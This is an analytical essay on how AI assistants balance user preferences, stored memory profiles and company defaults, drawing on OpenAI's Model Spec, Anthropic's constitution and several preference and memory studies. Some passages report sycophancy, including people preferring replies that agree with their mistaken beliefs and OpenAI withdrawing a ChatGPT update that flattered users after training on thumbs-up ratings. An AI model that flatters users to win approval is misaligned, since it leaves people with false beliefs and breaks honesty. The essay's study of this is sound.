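The case for following a user's preference is strongest in matters of taste, because the user is the one who has to read the reply. The default has no special authority here, since the company chose it for an average user and keeps changing it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates that made ChatGPT's replies more conversational in January 2026, more measured in February, and shorter, with less use of bullet points, in May. The best argument for the default is that length and format also affect content. A reply cut from 400 words to 150 may omit the one exception that applies to this user. To prevent this, a system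 can first decide which facts the reply must contain, then state them as briefly as the user likes.

A change in the default can also make a stored preference wrong. Suppose the system has recorded that a user likes replies half the default length. If the default drops from 400 words to 250, her replies will shrink from 200 words to 125. A system that stores departures from the default therefore has to refit them whenever the default changes.

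In matters of judgement, the user often knows things the model doesn't. An accountant asking about a tax rule, for example, doesn't need a beginner's introduction. But a user can't tell that a reply has left out a point she has never seen. If she always picks replies without counterarguments, her picks show that she prefers those replies, not whether a counterargument would have changed her decision. The default also leaves things out without consulting her. A reasonable compromise is to let her preference determine how much space a point gets and how bluntly the reply puts it, and let the default determine whether to include a point that could change her decision.

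A user's preference can't change what is true, but it can be a good reason to change what a model tells her. An assistant doesn't deceive a patient by leaving out survival statistics at her request, or a novelist by writing a requested speech full of confident errors, because both know what they are getting. But if a system infers from a user's choices that she likes reassurance and then gives her a more optimistic estimate, she ends up with a false belief she never agreed to and may base her plans on it.

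Picks are especially poor evidence here, because people can prefer a false reply without knowing that it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with a user's mistaken belief to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

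Safety defaults may protect the user or other people. An adult can accept risks to herself, and a nurse who asks about maximum doses may reasonably dislike warnings written for the general public. However, the system usually can't check that she is a nurse, and a profile built when she was well may be badly out of date in a crisis. An explicit request to drop the warnings is better evidence than a preference inferred from her choices, because it shows she has at least considered the matter. Her preference shouldn't override a default that protects other people, since they had no part in her choices. If she is right that the model refuses too much, the company should change the default for everyone, because that argument doesn't depend on her tastes.

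### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, gives each rule one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who can change the rule | Can an inferred preference change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | No |
| System | OpenAI only | No |
| Developer | Developers, explicitly | No |
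| User | Users or developers, explicitly | No |
| Guideline | Users or developers, explicitly or implicitly | Yes |

An inferred preference can therefore override only a guideline. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can all override a guideline, so a record of the user's choices could do so even if the user never stated the preference. OpenAI makes as many of its rules guidelines as it can, to avoid being paternalistic. In its example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

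For its own products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI adds that customisation and personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level. This leaves the status of saved settings unclear. A custom instruction that a user wrote months ago should be able to change a user-level default because it is explicit, but it is also a form of customisation, which should not be able to override that default. A cautious designer would have the user repeat the instruction in the conversation where she wants it to apply.

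Users can change most defaults that concern taste. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, describes most of that version as guidelines that users and developers can override. It also presents the warm conversational style as adaptable and the advice on formatting as a default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a lower-level rule against abuse, but should not help a user make a bomb.

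Root-level rules also cover some things a user might enjoy. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec that discourages replies likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A stored preference for a possessive companion couldn't override that section. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those revisions mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, and they mention no change to the levels of authority.

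Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It separates a few hard constraints, which nobody can lift, from behaviours that users and operators (the companies and developers who build products on the model) can adjust. Unless the operator has restricted these changes, a user can ask Claude to swear, to give harsher feedback, or, if there are no signs of risk, to stop suggesting professional help when she talks about personal struggles.

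In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to consider a user's deeper goals and the unspoken standards a reply should meet, such as keeping to the programming language she is already using. But Claude should avoid assuming too much about what she "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Honesty is much less adjustable. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even the white lies that many people consider polite, so Claude shouldn't praise bad work just because a user likes compliments.

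### ChatGPT's stored profile

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of separate facts. OpenAI later acknowledged that these often went stale and could contradict one another, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. In June 2026, the company introduced a new system, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as producing a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT writes this profile from the user's conversations and updates it in the background.

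OpenAI's announcement, published in Japanese as *ChatGPT メモリ機能のより強固な基盤* ("A stronger foundation for ChatGPT's memory"), describes three forms of preference. A user may tell the model how to reply, such as to stop bringing up Stan. She may state a personal constraint, such as being vegetarian. Or she may mention something that implies a preference, such as living near San Francisco, which suggests she wants local recommendations.

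On OpenAI's own tests, the score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, The Decoder reports. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* puts the 2025 score at 55.3%. In OpenAI's example, a vegetarian asks for help planning meals, and the model has to suggest vegetarian ones. Such a test measures whether the model applies a relevant preference, but not whether it leaves out one that doesn't fit the request.

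In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a preference about comfort becomes a judgement about what to recommend. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without the user's profile, the reply recommends several hawker centres, the city's famous food halls. With the profile, it ranks them last of five suggestions because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. A traveller might happily put up with a cramped table for that food. The reply still mentions the hawker centres and includes the reason for their ranking, so the user can disagree.

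According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct the profile by typing a correction into the summary page, highlighting a passage and correcting it, or selecting "Don't mention this again". The last option reduces later mentions but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory fully, users have to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copies. Some replies list the chats, files or memories that informed them, and users may be able to mark each one as relevant or not.

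The summary omits some of what ChatGPT remembers, and the sources under a reply may not include everything that influenced it. A user who corrects the summary therefore can't be sure she has corrected whatever was affecting her replies. She can avoid the profile by starting an unpersonalised temporary chat. Custom instructions are separate from the profile because users write them directly, and the settings for tone, warmth and emoji are also separate. OpenAI can still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off.

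### Whether people prefer replies that use memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study released in October 2026, tested the assumption that users are better off when an assistant uses what it knows about them. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a personal profile and a list of recent queries. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers' system retrieved nine entries from this material. One of three models then wrote two replies, one with the entries and one without. Participants chose the reply they preferred, without being told which one used the entries. After quality checks, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people.

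The models received one of three instructions about memory. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with each outcome. The last three rows cover the ordinary instruction only.

| | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
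| Aggressive: use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

The 3.2-point difference under the ordinary instruction could easily be chance. If each instruction accounted for about a third of the judgements, the margin of error is about 11 points, or more after accounting for repeated judgements by the same person. The 14.7-point difference under the aggressive instruction is harder to attribute to chance. The differences between models are large, but no weighting of the three models' figures reproduces the overall figures for the ordinary instruction, so the per-model and overall figures may come from different sets of judgements.

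For each person, the researchers selected the 15 queries where memory changed the reply most, so these percentages don't show how often memory helps in everyday use. Queries where memory made little difference, which may be the majority, hardly appear in the results. But the selection makes the study a good test of cases where a system must choose between the profile and the default.

Two examples show why relevance alone isn't enough to decide whether to use a stored preference. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The profile mentioned a film trilogy, so the reply with memory could answer directly, and the participant slightly preferred it. Another asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The reply with memory suggested noon because the profile described this as the participant's most productive time. The participant thought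 the reply without memory was much better, even though the remembered fact was relevant. Neither participant gave a reason, and the second pair of replies also differed in length and detail.

Participants who repeated their comparisons preferred the same reply only 68% of the time, so one bad reaction to a personalised reply is weak evidence that a user wants memory turned off.

Automatic judges chose replies with memory much more often than the participants did. On the 291 test pairs, in which participants had a strong preference, people chose the reply with memory 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and a pretrained reward model chose it 81.1% of the time. When the researchers removed the memories from the reward model's input, its share fell to 19.6%. Tuning an assistant with either judge would probably make it mention the user's life too often.

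The researchers then trained their own model to predict the choices of people who weren't in its training data. It combined 12 features and was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the reply without memory. A fairer baseline is to guess the more popular kind of reply for each of the three models that wrote the replies. That would have been right about 64% of the time, so the features added about 9 points.

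Headings (+0.65) and length (+0.57) had the largest weights in a fit to all 291 pairs. Participants tended to prefer the reply with memory when it was longer or had more headings than the other reply. Relevant memories (+0.39) and assumptions that the evidence justified (+0.32) also had positive weights, while assumptions that went beyond the query had a negative weight (−0.20). These weights describe associations, so adding headings to a reply wouldn't necessarily make people like it more.

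### Preferences applied in the wrong situation

A preference may be correct and relevant to the topic but unsuited to the circumstances. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *PairPref*. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one preference, one request and two situations, and the preference should guide the reply in only one of them. In one example, a coffee drinker who accepts only hand-poured single-origin coffee asks what to order at a market. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second.

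The researchers tested eight models in two ways. In the first test, each model chose from four prepared replies. Seven models succeeded in both situations for 54% to 66% of pairs, and Grok 4.6 did so for 24%. In the second, the models wrote their own replies, and another model judged them. Both replies suited their situations in only 4% to 18% of the scored pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the model applied the preference in both situations.

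In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right prepared reply each time, so it could recognise a good answer that set the preference aside. But when it wrote its own reply for the user with little credit, it kept to the preference and told her to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it.

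Filtering memories by topic wouldn't stop models from applying a preference where it doesn't belong. A relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, since a coffee preference, for example, is relevant to ordering coffee. A stricter prompt, which told models to distinguish between whether a preference is true and whether it applies, helped somewhat. It raised GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two suitable written replies from 17.9% to 26.8%. But in the multiple-choice test, the same prompt made seven of the eight models less likely to apply the preference where it belonged.

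The written results probably make the models look worse than they would to users. The researchers excluded replies that covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another if she has company, though a user might find such a reply helpful. The situations are also synthetic, and the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, since a real coffee enthusiast might rather drink nothing than have coffee from the urn. Two people agreed almost completely about when the preferences applied in 200 sampled pairs, but they assessed revised versions of the situations.

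Other benchmarks test different ways of misusing memory. As Lu and colleagues describe them, OP-Bench covers irrelevant personalisation, repetition and sycophancy, while PersistBench covers sycophancy and leakage, in which details from one part of a user's life appear in an unrelated request. PersistBench also includes cases where using memory helps. A system could pass a test for leakage and still fail the coffee example, where nothing irrelevant appears in the reply.

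### A threshold for matters of taste

For matters of taste, a designer can compare the chance that the preference is right with the cost of being wrong. Take the user who picked the shorter reply in 9 of 12 pairs. Her estimated weight on brevity is 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Those pairs differed only in length. In a new request, suppose the longer reply is also better organised, which gives it an advantage of 0.5. The short reply is better for her if her true weight is above 0.5:

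P(weight > 0.5) = Φ((0.78 − 0.5) / 0.53) = Φ(0.53) ≈ 0.70

The default can be wrong by keeping the long reply when she would prefer the short one, which is a missed override. The system can also override wrongly, by giving her the short reply when the long one would have been better. If a wrong override costs c times as much as a missed one, overriding has the lower expected cost when

P > c / (1 + c)

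If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50 and the model gives her the short reply. If a wrong override is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75 and the model keeps its default. A ratio of three might be reasonable because a user can easily see that a reply is too long and ask for a shorter one, but she may not notice what a short reply leaves out.

More picks could change the result. If she picked the shorter reply in 12 of 16 pairs, the probability would rise to 0.76, just above the threshold. With 36 of 48, it would be 0.94. The system could also ask her. If a missed override counts as a loss of 1 unit, keeping the default has an expected loss of 0.70 units, and overriding has an expected loss of 0.30 × 3 = 0.90. Asking is worthwhile if the question annoys her by less than 0.70 units, and her answer may also settle many later requests.

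The probability should also reflect doubt about whether the preference applies to the request. Suppose there is a 75% chance that it applies, and the longer reply is better if it doesn't. Even after 48 picks, the chance that the short reply is better is 0.94 × 0.75 = 0.71, so the model should again use the default. More picks of the same kind would make the weight more certain but wouldn't remove this doubt.

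Limits that protect truth and safety have to be set outside this calculation, however large c is. Setting c to 999 would require 99.9% confidence before an override, but the rule would still allow one whenever confidence in the user's preference was high enough. Even certainty that a user would rather hear that her business plan is sound is no evidence that it is. An override may also harm people whose preferences the system never measured, and no number of the user's choices can show how much harm she should be allowed to impose on them.

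### Whether choices show what a person wants on reflection

Even in matters of taste, using the threshold assumes that giving people what they prefer is good for them. Philosophers call this the preference-satisfaction view. Its defenders argue that people know more about their own lives than anyone else does, and that the alternatives let somebody else decide what is good for them. But people often choose hastily or without the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which a person's behaviour reveals, from true preferences, which she would have if she knew the facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. A choice made in a second and a half is evidence of a manifest preference, which may differ from the person's true preference.

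Harsanyi's refinement keeps preferences as the goal but requires better ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question that goal, arguing that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values. Two users might both pick a gentle review of a friend's novel, one out of kindness and the other to avoid an argument, and the record of their choices would be the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them.

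Slightly improving one of two options can test whether they are incommensurable for a user. Suppose the user picks a candid letter over a comforting one half the time. An editor then improves the candid letter, and the user picks the new version over the old one 73% of the time. Under the logistic model, the improvement is worth 1 point, so she should also pick the improved letter over the comforting one 73% of the time. If she still picks each half the time, no single set of scores fits her choices. A forced choice makes her pick one letter anyway, so the system records a preference she may not have.

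Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than follow preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This fits how people judge human professionals. A good editor adapts to an author's style but still points out a factual error, even if the author has always preferred praise. Defenders of preferences can reply that negotiated standards also come from what people want, and that those who lose the negotiation must live with other people's tastes. This reply is persuasive for tone and length, where users don't need to agree, but weaker for honesty, because an assistant that was honest only with users who liked honesty would be less trustworthy for everyone.

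Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the work on PRISM, and her colleagues take a position between these two in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). They see benefits in personalised models, including greater autonomy for users, but also risks such as over-reliance, loss of privacy and polarisation. They propose three tiers of control, in which governments set the outer limits, companies add their own restrictions, and users can personalise whatever remains. The proposal makes clear who is responsible for setting each limit but doesn't specify what the limits should be.

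Sycophancy is the hardest case for any of these views because users often enjoy it. In *PRISM-X*, the tuned models that participants preferred were also more sycophantic. A defender of preferences could plausibly say that people want honest advice on reflection, so flattery doesn't satisfy their true preferences. But the picks can't confirm this, and somebody has to decide what the user would want on reflection. A designer can give the user part of that decision by asking her, before she sees any replies, whether she wants to hear about serious problems in her work. If she says yes but keeps picking flattering replies, her stated wish is a better guide to what the assistant should mention, though her picks can still guide its tone.

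Overriding the default to follow a user's choices respects her autonomy, but if she can't see the profile inferred from them, the system may make decisions for her and, as in the problem of influenced preferences, may change what she wants. She has more control if the system shows her the inferred preference, lets her reject it, and sometimes offers replies that don't use it.

### The order of precedence

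A system has to combine the present request, the user's explicit settings, the preferences it has inferred, and the default. The table gives four possible orders of priority for these, all within the limits of truth and safety.

| Order, strongest first | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request, settings, inferred preferences, default | It puts what the user has stated ahead of guesses about her. | A poorly supported guess can displace a good default. |
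| Settings, request, inferred preferences, default | It lets people bind themselves in advance. | A user who wants one long reply must first change her settings. |
| Request, settings, default, inferred preferences | It prevents most unwanted personalisation. | Her picks affect only cases where the default has no view. |
| Whichever is most recent | It adapts quickly. | A passing remark can cancel a deliberate setting. |

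Some evidence supports ranking stated preferences above inferred ones. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 synthetic users who expressed their preferences in four ways, from plain statements to hints spread over several conversations. The models followed preferences less well as users expressed them more implicitly. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, used a similar order. At the same level of authority, it ranked explicit instructions above implicit ones, and only then later instructions above earlier ones.

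The first order suits most assistants, provided that an inferred preference overrides the default only in matters of taste and only after passing a threshold. The second order makes sense when a user has deliberately set a rule to restrain herself, as Alice did when she asked for unhealthy food to be refused. Even then, the user needs some way to cancel the rule, perhaps after a delay.

The circumstances of a request, as well as its instructions, can show that a stored preference doesn't apply. Suppose a user has set her assistant to give short replies, and her choices suggest that she dislikes headings. She asks for a handover document for a colleague who is taking over her project. She doesn't mention length or headings, but the colleague will read the document, so what he needs to find in it matters more than her own reading tastes. The assistant can write the document at full length with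 headings and add a short note to her in the style she prefers.
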